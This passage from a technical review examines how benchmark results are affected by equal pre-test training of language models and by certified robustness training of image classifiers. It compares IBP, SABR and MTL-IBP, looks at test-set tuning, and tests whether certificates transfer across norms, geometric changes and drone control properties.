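The designs so far assume that researchers control the training, but often researchers have only finished models from different developers, with unknown training data. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues doubt that anyone can reliably detect or forbid training on the test task. They therefore give every model the same task training before comparing them, which erased the newer models' lead over older ones.

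The extra training used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for the general knowledge test and about 600,000 problems for the mathematics test. Older models improved far more than newer ones, which suggests that the newer ones had already been trained on similar material.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then deliberately reproduced the effect. They fine-tuned copies of older models on the task data, and the copies beat the originals by roughly as much as newer models beat older ones. Training both groups further on the task removed the lead.

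They also showed that the newer models' lead can depend heavily on question format. On two other benchmarks, newer models had no significant lead when the grader checked which answer text a model gave the highest probability, but they had a large lead when the same questions came with lettered options. On the general knowledge test, removing the lettered options eliminated the lead, so much of what had looked like greater knowledge was skill at multiple-choice questions.

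Later work supports the remedy but also shows its limits. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied it to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. Average agreement between the benchmarks' rankings rose from 0.52 to 0.76, on a scale where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relationship. They say the method measures a model's potential after adaptation, and that direct testing is still the way to judge whether a model is ready for use. The method also needs suitable training data and permission to fine-tune, which some commercial providers don't readily give.

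In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) prepared one model separately with 1,000 examples from each of several datasets, and its accuracy on a mathematics test varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. Their alternative trains the model first on one labelled example, then on the test questions themselves, rewarding whichever answer it gives most often. Under this preparation, specially trained reasoning models almost entirely lost their average lead of 27 points over their base model. Models trained on the outputs of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, kept an advantage, so equal preparation doesn't erase every difference. The majority-vote reward looks unsuitable for safety tests, though, because a model that usually complies with harmful requests would be rewarded for complying.

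Incentives provide another argument for giving every model the same preparation. In *Leaderboard Incentives*, Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026) model a leaderboard as a game in which developers can put effort into raising their scores. They prove that ordinary leaderboards generally have no stable outcome, because some developer always has a reason to change its effort. With enough common preparation, further practice gains little for any model. Under certain assumptions, there is then a single stable outcome, in which no developer puts effort into the benchmark and models rank by underlying quality. In their case study, after 3,000 steps of common training, a developer would have needed at least 384,668 more steps to change the ranking. The proof assumes that a single underlying quality determines the right order, which is doubtful for safety because a model can be good at protecting privacy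 and bad at spotting fraud.

Equal preparation suits a company that is choosing a base model to put through its own refusal training. The company cares about how safe each candidate will be after that training, and a candidate's current refusal rate may be a poor predictor of that.

Training every model on harmless questions in the same format can also help with tests of dangerous knowledge. A low score on these tests is reassuring only if the model lacks the knowledge and isn't merely unused to the format, so researchers can check whether the score stays low after this training. Format clearly matters on these tests. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of removing hazardous biology from training data, reports that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 72% on a multiple-choice test of such knowledge but 46% on a subset presented without the answer options. The subset may also contain harder questions,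 so format may not explain the whole gap.

Giving chatbots the same training before testing them hides safety differences between the versions people already use. Suppose one chatbot refuses 95% of harmful requests and another refuses 60%. If both refuse equally often after evaluators give them the same refusal training, the second is still more dangerous to release, because its users won't get the version the evaluators trained.

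Giving the comparison model the same training is also the wrong way to find out whether a safety method works. If the method consists of training on certain harm categories, this removes the difference under study. Nor does it make scores on the trained specification any better at predicting behaviour elsewhere, since every model may now have the same inflated score.

Evaluators can still give models equal preparation for a benchmark if they follow it with held-out tests. Suppose two chatbots receive identical privacy training and both reach a 5% violation rate on privacy, but one has a 20% violation rate on fraud and the other 30%. Suppose they also refuse harmless requests that resemble violations at similar rates. Unequal practice on the privacy benchmark is then unlikely to explain the 10-point difference, though one developer may have trained specifically against fraud.

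## How does certified training build the tested property into the loss?

Certified training puts the tested property directly into the loss, so its formulas show exactly what training and test have in common. The usual property, an unchanged label within a small distance, is called local robustness. For a classifier *f*, an image *x* with correct label *y* and a distance ε, it requires:

*f*(*x*′) = *y* for every *x*′ with ‖*x*′ − *x*‖<sub>∞</sub> ≤ ε

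The subscript ∞ means the distance between two images is the largest change in any one pixel value. CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark, consists of small colour photographs in ten classes. Researchers usually test models on it at ε = 2/255 or 8/255, which lets each of an image's 3,072 colour values shift by up to 2 or 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255.

Attacking a network can only show that it lacks this property. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with a handwritten eight. An attack with 200 steps and 10 restarts failed to change the network's answer, but an exhaustive search found an image within the same distance of the original that the network classified as a two.

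Networks trained to withstand attacks are very hard to verify. For *CTBENCH*, a benchmark of certified training methods, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) trained such a network, which withstood strong attacks on 72% of CIFAR-10 images with perturbations of up to 2/255. Their verifier had 1,000 seconds per image and couldn't prove robustness for any of the first ten. The network may well be robust on many of those 72%, but nobody can prove it in a reasonable time. Certified training therefore aims for a network that is robust and whose robustness is easy to prove.

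### From intervals to a loss

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the simplest way to get a proof into the loss. It computes a range for every number in the network, without recording how those numbers depend on one another:

1. Each pixel starts with the range from *x* − ε to *x* + ε, which has centre μ = *x* and radius *r* = ε.
2. A linear layer multiplies its inputs by weights *W* and adds constants *b*. The new centre is *W*μ + *b*. The new radius is |*W*|*r*, where |*W*| holds the absolute values of the weights, because in the worst case every input deviates in whichever direction does the most harm.
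3. A ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Its output never falls when its input rises, so IBP applies it to the two ends of each range.
4. At the last layer, IBP computes a lower bound *m<sub>i</sub>* on each margin, meaning the score of the correct class minus the score of wrong class *i*.

If every lower bound is positive, no image in the region can change the label, and the proof is complete.

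Cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, depends only on these margins. IBP training replaces the actual margins with their lower bounds:

*L*<sub>IBP</sub>(*x*, ε) = ln(1 + Σ<sub>*i*≠*y*</sub> e<sup>−*m<sub>i</sub>*</sup>)

The resulting loss is at least as large as the loss on any image in the region. Training lowers it by raising the bounds. When training and verification both use IBP, the verifier checks whether those same bounds are positive, so the loss is a continuous version of the verifier's pass/fail test.

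The calculation takes about as much compute as running the network twice. Training on the IBP loss from the start is unstable, so Gowal and colleagues begin with the ordinary loss and gradually move as much as half the weight to the IBP loss while raising the radius from zero.

### A network with two hidden neurons

A tiny invented network shows what this training rewards. It has one input, *x* = 0.5, and ε = 0.1, so the region runs from 0.4 to 0.6. There are two classes and therefore one margin:

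- *h*<sub>1</sub> = ReLU(2*x* − 0.5)
- *h*<sub>2</sub> = ReLU(0.7 − *x*)
- margin = *h*<sub>1</sub> + *h*<sub>2</sub> − 0.5

IBP gives *h*<sub>1</sub> a range of 0.3 to 0.7 and *h*<sub>2</sub> a range of 0.1 to 0.3. The lower bound on the margin is therefore 0.3 + 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.1, so the proof fails.

The network is in fact robust. *h*<sub>1</sub> is lowest at *x* = 0.4 and *h*<sub>2</sub> at *x* = 0.6, so no single input minimizes both. Both neurons stay above zero throughout the region, so the margin simplifies to (2*x* − 0.5) + (0.7 − *x*) − 0.5 = *x* − 0.3, and its true minimum is +0.1. The IBP loss is ln(1 + e<sup>0.1</sup>) = 0.744, while the true worst-case loss is ln(1 + e<sup>−0.1</sup>) = 0.644.

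Training can close this gap without making the network more robust. Suppose it changes the weights so that *h*<sub>1</sub> = ReLU(*x*) and *h*<sub>2</sub> is always 0.2. The margin is still *x* − 0.3 everywhere in the region, so the network behaves as before. But the new weights raise the IBP bound to 0.4 + 0.2 − 0.5 = +0.1, so the verifier now certifies the image.

Training can raise the bound while making the network less robust. With *h*<sub>1</sub> = ReLU(1.5*x* − 0.25) and *h*<sub>2</sub> = 0.2, the IBP bound is +0.05, so the proof still succeeds. The true minimum is also 0.05, which is half the true minimum of the original network, which IBP could not certify.

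Gowal and colleagues observed this adaptation in real networks. IBP's bounds are often very loose on networks trained in other ways. But after IBP training at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, IBP alone bounded the error rate under worst-case changes at 68.4%, and a solver that needs far more computation lowered that bound only to 68.0%. At 2/255, the solver lowered the bound more, from 55.9% to 50.0%. They warn that training on one verifier's bound tends to produce networks that are hard to verify with any other method, so they used the more powerful solver for their comparisons.

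A bound that measures robustness poorly in an ordinary network can still work well as a training loss. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) compared IBP with a much tighter method, CROWN, on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Training with IBP led to certified robustness on 86.8% of images, against 70.2% with CROWN. They prove that a perfect optimiser would do at least as well with a strictly tighter bound. They argue that tighter bounds are harder to optimise in practice because they can make the loss jump suddenly or react sharply to small changes in the weights.

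The adaptation lowers clean accuracy, the share of unaltered images a network classifies correctly. In CTBench, an IBP-trained network's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 67.5%, compared with 91.3% for ordinary training.

### Leaving the proof to a stronger verifier

Newer methods loosen the requirement during training and rely on a better verifier afterwards. SABR, which Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, introduced, applies IBP to only a small part of the region. It first runs an attack to find a point *x*<sub>adv</sub> where the loss is high. It then draws a box of radius λε around that point, with λ between 0 and 1, and shifts the box if necessary to keep it inside the region. With *x*<sub>λ</sub> as the centre of the box, the loss is:

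*L*<sub>SABR</sub> = *L*<sub>IBP</sub>(*x*<sub>λ</sub>, λε)

Small boxes help because the ranges grow quickly inside a network. Müller and colleagues found that most linear layers widened them by a factor of 10 to 100.

MTL-IBP instead mixes two losses. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, define it as a weighted average of the loss at the attack point and the IBP loss over the whole region:

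*L*<sub>MTL-IBP</sub> = (1 − α) *L*(*x*<sub>adv</sub>) + α *L*<sub>IBP</sub>(*x*, ε)

Setting α to 0 gives ordinary training against attacks, and setting it to 1 gives IBP training. SABR moves between the same two extremes as λ goes from 0 to 1.

In the original two-neuron network, the worst point is *x* = 0.4. With λ = 0.1, SABR's box runs from 0.40 to 0.42, which gives a lower bound of +0.08 and a loss of 0.654. MTL-IBP with α = 0.01 gives a loss of 0.645. Both are close to the true worst-case loss of 0.644, so minimizing them puts much less pressure on the weights to suit IBP. But neither loss proves anything about the whole region, because SABR's box leaves out 90% of it and an attack on a real network can miss the worst point.

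The proof comes later, from a verifier such as MN-BaB. It keeps track of how neurons depend on one another, and when its bounds are still too loose, it splits the problem into cases according to whether a given ReLU is on or off. CTBench scored the same CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255 with verifiers of different strengths. The figures are percentages of images:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Certified by IBP | Certified by CROWN-IBP | Certified by MN-BaB |
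|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.5 | 54.2 | 54.6 | 56.0 |
| SABR | 77.9 | 12.1 | 44.8 | 63.6 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8 | 0.6 | 23.3 | 64.4 |

Judged by IBP, the MTL-IBP network looks almost worthless. Judged by MN-BaB, it is the best of the three.

Grader overlap is less worrying here than in Gupta and colleagues' jailbreak training, where the guard classifiers could miss the same failures. However the network was trained, a correct verifier never certifies an image that has a counterexample, rounding errors aside. Using IBP for both training and testing therefore can't produce false passes, but it can make comparisons unfair, because for networks trained in other ways, IBP fails to complete proofs that a stronger verifier would complete.

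The final verifier can also influence training. De Palma and colleagues explain that weaker verifiers need larger values of α. Müller and colleagues saw the same dependence in SABR. As they shrank the box, the share of images that IBP could certify fell quickly, while the share that MN-BaB could certify rose at first and fell only once the boxes became very small. Tuning α or λ for the best MN-BaB score therefore lets MN-BaB influence the network, even though it never appears in the loss.

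### What is new in the test

A typical certified-training experiment compares with its test as follows:

| | In training | In the test |
|---|---|---|
| Property | The label stays correct | Same |
| Distance | Largest change to any pixel value | Same |
| Radius | ε, or somewhat more | ε |
| Images | Training set | Other images from the same dataset |
| Verifier | IBP, on all or part of the region | Often a stronger one |

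Certified accuracy is measured on new images, so it would be low for a network that satisfied the property around every training image but failed around most others. Mao and colleagues found that networks trained with published settings often fitted the training images much better than new ones, so they strengthened a penalty on large weights until the scores on the two sets of images roughly matched.

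Everything else in the table limits what a higher score can show. A higher score is good evidence that more images of this kind are provably safe from small pixel changes, but it is not direct evidence about other changes, such as rotations. The radius, which researchers choose by convention, also limits how useful the property is.

### Why the training radius is sometimes larger

Developers often train at a larger radius than they test at. Gowal and colleagues trained their best MNIST network for a test radius of ε = 0.1 at a radius of 0.2, and their best one for a test radius of 0.2 at 0.4. They report that larger training radii produce robust networks that generalise better.

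The two-neuron network illustrates a possible reason. Its IBP bound equals the clean margin minus *S*ε, where *S* is the sum of the absolute weights on *x*. Initially, the bound at ε = 0.1 is 0.2 − 3 × 0.1 = −0.1. If training reduces *S* only until this bound is barely positive, *S* ends just below 2. A new image with a clean margin of 0.15 then gets a bound of about 0.15 − 0.2 = −0.05 and fails. Training at a radius of 0.15 would have pushed *S* below 1.33, giving the same image a bound of about +0.02 at the tested radius. The larger radius leaves some slack for images with smaller clean margins than the training examples.

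Training at a larger radius than the tested one usually lowers clean accuracy, so the best training radius depends on the method and on what the developer values. CTBench trained all its MNIST networks for ε = 0.1 at a radius of 0.2. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, it trained SABR networks at 3/255 but IBP and MTL-IBP networks at 2/255.

Training at a larger radius than the test uses does not make the tested specification even partly held out. A proof at 0.2 also covers every image within 0.1, so the training property implies the tested one.

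### Better tuning and smaller advances

All these methods have settings that trade clean accuracy against certified accuracy. Papers have usually reported one combination per method, which makes it hard to tell whether a new method is better or was just tuned more carefully. CTBench tuned eight methods systematically and found that some claimed advances shrank. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the best published result for a newer method beat IBP by 0.52 points of certified accuracy, but the lead in CTBench was 0.15 points. CTBench also corrected errors in how earlier code normalised data inside the network, and Mao and colleagues say they can't fully separate the effects of these fixes from those of the tuning.

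*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) went further and searched for each method's full Pareto front, the set of results where neither accuracy can rise without the other falling. An automated search varied more than ten settings, including the learning rate, the training radius, the strength of the attack, and α or λ. Each method got the same budget of three runs of 100 trials per benchmark, much as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave every language model the same preparation. The search compared candidates with verifiers that need less compute, then scored the finalists with a stronger one, αβ-CROWN.

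The search found better trade-offs for almost every method. The table compares figures from earlier papers with one result from each new front. It lists clean accuracy first, then certified accuracy, both in per cent. Tiny ImageNet is a harder dataset with 200 classes.

| Benchmark | Method | Earlier papers | After the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 66.8 / 52.9 | 71.4 / 55.5 |
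| | SABR | 79.2 / 62.8 | 82.0 / 64.1 |
| | MTL-IBP | 80.1 / 63.2 | 80.0 / 64.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 48.9 / 35.0 | 52.6 / 35.1 |
| | SABR | 52.4 / 35.1 | 54.9 / 35.0 |
| | MTL-IBP | 53.4 / 35.4 | 54.2 / 35.3 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 25.9 / 17.9 | 34.2 / 20.8 |
| | SABR | 28.9 / 20.5 | 40.6 / 28.9 |
| | MTL-IBP | 37.6 / 26.1 | 39.8 / 30.5 |

At 8/255, years of new methods have barely raised certified accuracy. Their apparent advantage was mostly in clean accuracy, where MTL-IBP's lead over IBP falls from 4.4 points to 1.6 in this table. This is partly because later work had dropped the gradual shift from the ordinary loss to the IBP loss, which the search showed older methods need.

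Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at small radii was greater than people had assumed. Their figures support this clearly on Tiny ImageNet, where SABR's lead over IBP in certified accuracy grows from 2.6 points to 8.1. The support is less clear on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Scores are higher than before, but MTL-IBP's lead over IBP in certified accuracy shrinks from 10.4 points to about 8.5, because IBP had been tuned even less well than MTL-IBP.

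### Which images chose the settings

Kaulen and colleagues chose these settings by their scores on the test set. They call the practice "clearly problematic" but followed it to keep their results comparable with earlier work, and they name CTBench as another example of it. Mao and colleagues describe the images they certified as a validation set. But their CIFAR-10 counts add up to 10,000 images, the size of the standard test set, and elsewhere they call MNIST's 10,000 images its test set.

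The networks never trained on these images, so an ordinary check for item overlap would find none. But researchers used the images to help choose which network to report, so they don't count as held out. Researchers can also select among random seeds. According to Mao and colleagues, earlier papers trained each network with three seeds and reported only the best result. CTBench used one fixed seed for its main results. Its MTL-IBP network scored 64.4% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, while the average over three seeds was 64.0%.

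A simple calculation shows roughly how much selection could matter. With 10,000 images and a certified accuracy near 35%, the standard error is about half a percentage point. If 300 equally good networks made independent errors, the highest-scoring one would score about 1.4 points above its true rate. Real networks tend to fail on the same images, which reduces the effect. Six CTBench networks all failed to certify the same 2,350 CIFAR-10 images at 2/255, whereas independent errors would have produced about 35 such images. But MTL-IBP's published lead over IBP at 8/255 was only half a point, so even a small bias could account for it.

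To measure the effect directly, Kaulen and colleagues repeated the search on CIFAR-10 with a fifth of the training images set aside for choosing the settings, and scored the chosen networks on the test set. The new fronts were worse than the old ones for every method at 2/255, and almost everywhere at 8/255. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated how well these methods work on new images. If the new networks trained on only the remaining four-fifths, some of the drop would come from having less training data.

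Choosing settings by their test-set results inflates the certified percentage, which people use to predict how the network will do on photographs nobody has checked. The individual proofs remain valid, so a photograph that αβ-CROWN certifies is safe within the stated radius however the network was chosen. Comparisons between methods with the same search budget are less distorted, since each method had a similar chance to benefit from luck. Developers can avoid the problem by choosing settings on images held out from the training set and using the test set only once, at the end.

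## Do networks certified for one property satisfy others?

A certificate proves one property and whatever logically follows from it, such as the same property at a smaller radius. Any other improvement depends on how training changed the network and has to be tested for separately.

### Properties that imply others

Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, compared several definitions of robustness. Each covers every input *x* within a distance ε of a given image *x̂*:

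| Definition | Condition |
|---|---|
| Classification robustness | The correct class gets the highest score |
| Standard robustness | The scores change by at most a fixed amount: ‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x̂*)‖ ≤ δ |
| Lipschitz robustness | The scores change by at most *L* times the change in the input: ‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x̂*)‖ ≤ *L*‖*x* − *x̂*‖ |

Lipschitz robustness implies standard robustness. If the input changes by at most ε, the scores change by at most *L*ε, so standard robustness holds with δ = *L*ε. The converse fails because standard robustness allows the scores to change by the full δ after a tiny change in the input.

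Casadio and colleagues trained small networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing, and on German traffic signs. The training added a penalty for violations that an attack could find. A verifier called Marabou then checked 200 test images from each dataset, with ε = 0.1, δ = 10 and *L* = 10. The table shows the percentage of images on which each network had each property:

| Trained for | Fashion: classification | Fashion: standard | Fashion: Lipschitz | Signs: classification | Signs: standard | Signs: Lipschitz |
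|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Standard robustness | 2.0 | 65.8 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 24.0 | 0.0 |
| Lipschitz robustness | 34.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 4.5 | 97.0 | 0.0 |

The Lipschitz-trained networks did very well on standard robustness, even though they did not satisfy Lipschitz robustness on a single image. The settings probably explain this. The logical implication can't, since it applies only to networks that are Lipschitz robust. With *L* = 10 and ε = 0.1, Lipschitz robustness would limit the change in the scores to 1, while the standard test allowed 10. A network whose scores change by up to 50 per unit of input change would have them move by at most 5 within the region. It would pass the standard test but fail the Lipschitz test, which allows only 10 per unit.

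Casadio and colleagues recommend training for the stronger property to verify the weaker one. Their results support this, but the Lipschitz networks were also trained towards a limit ten times tighter. A network trained for standard robustness with δ = 1 would show how much of the benefit comes from the tighter limit alone.

On Fashion-MNIST, the network trained for standard robustness gained 65.3 points on that property but only 0.5 on classification robustness, a transfer ratio of 0.01. Standard robustness at δ = 10 lets the correct class lose 10 points while a rival gains 10, so it guarantees that the label stays the same only if the correct class started more than 20 points ahead. It also doesn't require the original label to be correct. Casadio and colleagues point out that the two definitions differ most on ambiguous images. If the probability of the correct class falls from 51% to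 49%, the label may change even though the output barely does, while a rise from 51% to 91% changes the output a great deal but not the label.

A logical implication also helps little when training fails to achieve the stronger property. Casadio and colleagues trained another network to give the correct class a probability above 0.52, which would guarantee that class ranks first. Classification robustness on Fashion-MNIST rose only from 1.5% to 2.0%. Marabou can't handle the step that usually turns scores into probabilities, so the verified networks left it out. This may partly explain the small gain, because a raw score above 0.52 isn't necessarily the highest.

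### A drone that trained for smoothness

Control systems offer a different test, because engineers can write down what a controller should do in particular situations. In *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025) studied a simulated drone a few centimetres across, modelled on a gliding seed. A small neural network steers it along a sloping line by shifting its centre of mass. They trained one version only to imitate a conventional controller. They trained another for Lipschitz robustness as well, which encourages the network to respond to small changes in input with only small changes in output.

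They then verified four properties that neither version had been trained to satisfy. The first requires the network to command a downward pitch whenever the drone is at least some distance *y*\* above the line. A smaller *y*\* makes the property stricter, so the score is the smallest *y*\* for which the proof succeeds. Lipschitz training improved this score from 46 to 30.

Kessler and colleagues also tested networks trained directly on this property. Such training requires translating a logical statement into a loss. Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026) examine these translations in detail in *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*. One translation, DL2, turns the condition *a* ≤ *b* into a loss of max(*a* − *b*, 0), which is zero when the condition holds and grows with the violation. The drone network trained with DL2 reached 30, and one trained with a different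 translation reached 27. General smoothness training therefore achieved 84% to 100% of the improvement from training on the property itself.

The other three properties couldn't have shown transfer. Every network scored 42 on the mirror-image property, which concerns a drone below the line, including the networks trained on it. The third property failed for both the imitation network and the Lipschitz-trained one, and the fourth held for every network tested. The one success has little practical value because horizontal positions in the training data span about 41 units, so a guarantee that begins 30 units above the line covers very little of the flight.

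A test of the whole system gave more useful evidence, because it measured something closer to what an engineer wants than any rule about individual commands. Kessler and colleagues computed every path the drone could take from a range of starting heights, with its other starting conditions fixed. The drone was guaranteed to be within 2 units of the line after 20 seconds with the Lipschitz-trained network, but not with the imitation network. They caution that one network may have learned to steer better than the other, which would account for part of the difference.

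### How much one distance guarantees about another

For image classifiers, the gap between what a certificate implies and what people test can be worked out exactly. The certificates discussed so far use ℓ<sub>∞</sub>, the largest change to any pixel value. Another common measure, ℓ<sub>2</sub>, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For a change *v* to an image with *n* values:

‖*v*‖<sub>∞</sub> ≤ ‖*v*‖<sub>2</sub> ≤ √*n* ‖*v*‖<sub>∞</sub>

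A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so √*n* is about 55.4. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, this gives:

| Certificate | What it guarantees in the other measure | Usual test radius in that measure |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ<sub>∞</sub> radius 8/255 | ℓ<sub>2</sub> radius 0.031 | 0.5 |
| ℓ<sub>2</sub> radius 0.5 | ℓ<sub>∞</sub> radius 2.3/255 | 8/255 |

The first guarantee is small because an ℓ<sub>2</sub> change can be concentrated in a single value. A change of 0.5 to one value is within the ℓ<sub>2</sub> limit but 16 times the ℓ<sub>∞</sub> limit. The second guarantee is small because an ℓ<sub>∞</sub> change can be spread across every value. If all 3,072 values change by 8/255, the ℓ<sub>2</sub> size is 1.74, more than three times the ℓ<sub>2</sub> limit.

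Attacks use the parts of each region that lie outside the other. In *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*, Jiang, Cheung and Singh (2024) attacked an ordinary network for handwritten digits, with limits of 0.1 for ℓ<sub>∞</sub> and 0.5 for ℓ<sub>2</sub>. All 9,984 of the ℓ<sub>∞</sub> attacks fell outside the ℓ<sub>2</sub> region, and 98.95% of the ℓ<sub>2</sub> attacks fell outside the ℓ<sub>∞</sub> region.

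### Training on one distance and testing on the other

Jiang and colleagues trained separate networks for ℓ<sub>∞</sub> and ℓ<sub>2</sub> robustness and certified each on both. They used SABR, which bounds the loss over a small box around an attack point, and adapted it for ℓ<sub>2</sub>. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent, and its last column applies the crossover contrast, the average advantage of matched over mismatched training:

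| Dataset | Radii (ℓ<sub>∞</sub>, ℓ<sub>2</sub>) | ℓ<sub>∞</sub>-trained, tested on ℓ<sub>∞</sub> | ℓ<sub>∞</sub>-trained, tested on ℓ<sub>2</sub> | ℓ<sub>2</sub>-trained, tested on ℓ<sub>∞</sub> | ℓ<sub>2</sub>-trained, tested on ℓ<sub>2</sub> | Contrast (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255, 0.5 | 36.3 | 6.0 | 0.0 | 56.5 | 43.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255, 0.25 | 60.3 | 67.3 | 5.8 | 71.4 | 29.3 |
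| CIFAR-100 | 2/255, 0.25 | 26.4 | 16.0 | 2.4 | 37.4 | 22.7 |
| MNIST | 0.3, 1.0 | 92.1 | 69.6 | 0.0 | 94.5 | 58.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1/255, 36/255 | 19.4 | 19.4 | 2.9 | 30.6 | 13.9 |

In the first row, matched training scores 36.3 points higher on the ℓ<sub>∞</sub> test and 50.5 points higher on the ℓ<sub>2</sub> test, an average of 43.4. The mean score on the trained property is 46.4. An ordinary network would probably have scored about zero on both tests, which would make the reuse share 0.94. Someone who saw only the matched scores would greatly overestimate how robust these networks are to small changes in general.

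The second row shows that this depends on the radius. At the smaller radii, ℓ<sub>∞</sub> training certifies 67.3% of images on the ℓ<sub>2</sub> test, only about 4 points less than ℓ<sub>2</sub> training does. Very little of this follows from the ℓ<sub>∞</sub> certificate itself, which at 2/255 guarantees robustness only within an ℓ<sub>2</sub> radius of 0.008. The network also became robust to many changes that its training specification didn't cover.

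Almost no certified robustness transfers from ℓ<sub>2</sub> to ℓ<sub>∞</sub> in any row. This may be partly because the verifier fails to prove robustness that the networks have. The ℓ<sub>2</sub> training used boxes about a hundred-thousandth of the full radius, so it was close to ordinary adversarial training, which tends to produce networks that are hard to verify. The CIFAR-10 network that scored 0.0% at 8/255 must still be robust to ℓ<sub>∞</sub> changes of up to 2.3/255 on at least 56.5% of images, because its ℓ<sub>2</sub> certificates imply it.

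### Training on both distances

The obvious remedy is to train on both measures. Jiang and colleagues tried several ways of combining the two losses, in a framework they call CURE. They also tested a third measure, ℓ<sub>1</sub>, the sum of the absolute changes, which played no part in any network's loss. These are the CIFAR-10 results at the larger radii, with an ℓ<sub>1</sub> radius of 1.0:

| Training | Clean accuracy | ℓ<sub>∞</sub> | ℓ<sub>2</sub> | ℓ<sub>1</sub> | All three at once |
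|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ<sub>∞</sub> only | 51.8 | 36.3 | 6.0 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| ℓ<sub>2</sub> only | 78.6 | 0.0 | 56.5 | 75.8 | 0.0 |
| Joint: add the two losses | 51.3 | 23.9 | 34.0 | 38.6 | 21.4 |
| Max: use the larger loss | 51.5 | 33.9 | 19.5 | 21.6 | 16.8 |
| Random: half the images for each | 53.0 | 28.9 | 28.0 | 34.6 | 24.0 |
| Scratch: Max with two additions | 49.5 | 34.2 | 28.1 | 32.0 | 26.3 |
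| Finetune: adapt an ℓ<sub>∞</sub> network | 40.2 | 30.2 | 30.8 | 34.8 | 29.3 |

The additions in Scratch push the network toward similar safety margins under both measures, and use the parts of ordinary training that don't conflict with certified training.

The best combined network certifies 29.3% of images on all three measures, compared with 3.5% for ℓ<sub>∞</sub> training alone. The paper's abstract reports the 25.8-point gain as if it were the final score. Most of the gain came from adding ℓ<sub>2</sub> to the training, which improved the ℓ<sub>2</sub> score directly, so it is not transfer. The combined networks still certify fewer images on ℓ<sub>2</sub> than the specialist does, at most 34.0% compared with 56.5%.

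The ℓ<sub>1</sub> column measures transfer, but a rather undemanding kind. Every combined network scores 2 to 7 points higher on ℓ<sub>1</sub> than on ℓ<sub>2</sub>, so the ℓ<sub>1</sub> score adds little information. Even the ℓ<sub>2</sub> specialist does better on ℓ<sub>1</sub> than on ℓ<sub>2</sub>, which would give it a transfer ratio above 1 for ℓ<sub>1</sub>, while its ratio for ℓ<sub>∞</sub> would be zero. As with Luz de Araujo and Roth's sentiment models, the ratio depends heavily on which test researchers hold out.

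### Rotations, shears and patches

A tougher check uses changes that no distance limit describes well. Jiang and colleagues certified their CIFAR-10 networks against small rotations and shears, and against an attacker who can repaint any 2×2 patch of pixels. None of these appeared in the training. The figures are again percentages of images:

| Training | Rotation up to 10° | Rotation up to 2° with 2% shear | Rotation, scaling, contrast and brightness | Average of the three | 2×2 patch |
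|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ<sub>∞</sub> only | 27.8 | 33.2 | 23.3 | 28.1 | 0.0 |
| ℓ<sub>2</sub> only | 36.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.2 | 0.0 |
| Joint | 35.0 | 41.4 | 28.2 | 34.9 | 0.2 |
| Max | 33.7 | 39.0 | 23.3 | 32.0 | 0.1 |
| Random | 35.1 | 40.9 | 26.2 | 34.1 | 16.0 |
| Scratch | 34.2 | 39.6 | 24.9 | 32.9 | 10.1 |

Training on both distances helps with the geometric changes. According to the paper's caption, Scratch has the best average, but in the reported numbers Joint has the best, 6.8 points above ℓ<sub>∞</sub> training. This is the study's best evidence that a broader training specification can improve robustness to changes outside it.

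On handwritten digits, the same comparison shows almost no difference. The best combined network averages 64.0% on four geometric tests, and the network trained only for ℓ<sub>∞</sub> averages 63.4%. Jiang and colleagues certified 1,000 digits, too few to distinguish these scores reliably.

The patch results are harder to interpret. A 2×2 patch in a colour image contains 12 values, and repainting them can produce an ℓ<sub>2</sub> change of up to 3.5, far outside the trained region. Joint and Random train on the same two properties, yet one certifies 0.2% of images and the other 16.0%. The training properties alone are evidently not enough to predict transfer, although ruling out luck would require repeated runs. It is also unclear which networks were tested, because the caption lists radii for CIFAR-10 that the paper uses elsewhere for Tiny ImageNet.

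The abstract's gains on CIFAR-10, 6.8 points for geometric changes and 16.0 for patches, come from different networks. Choosing the best variant separately for each test means the tests are not fully held out. The effect is small here, since the Random variant alone gains 6.0 points for geometric changes and 16.0 for patches.

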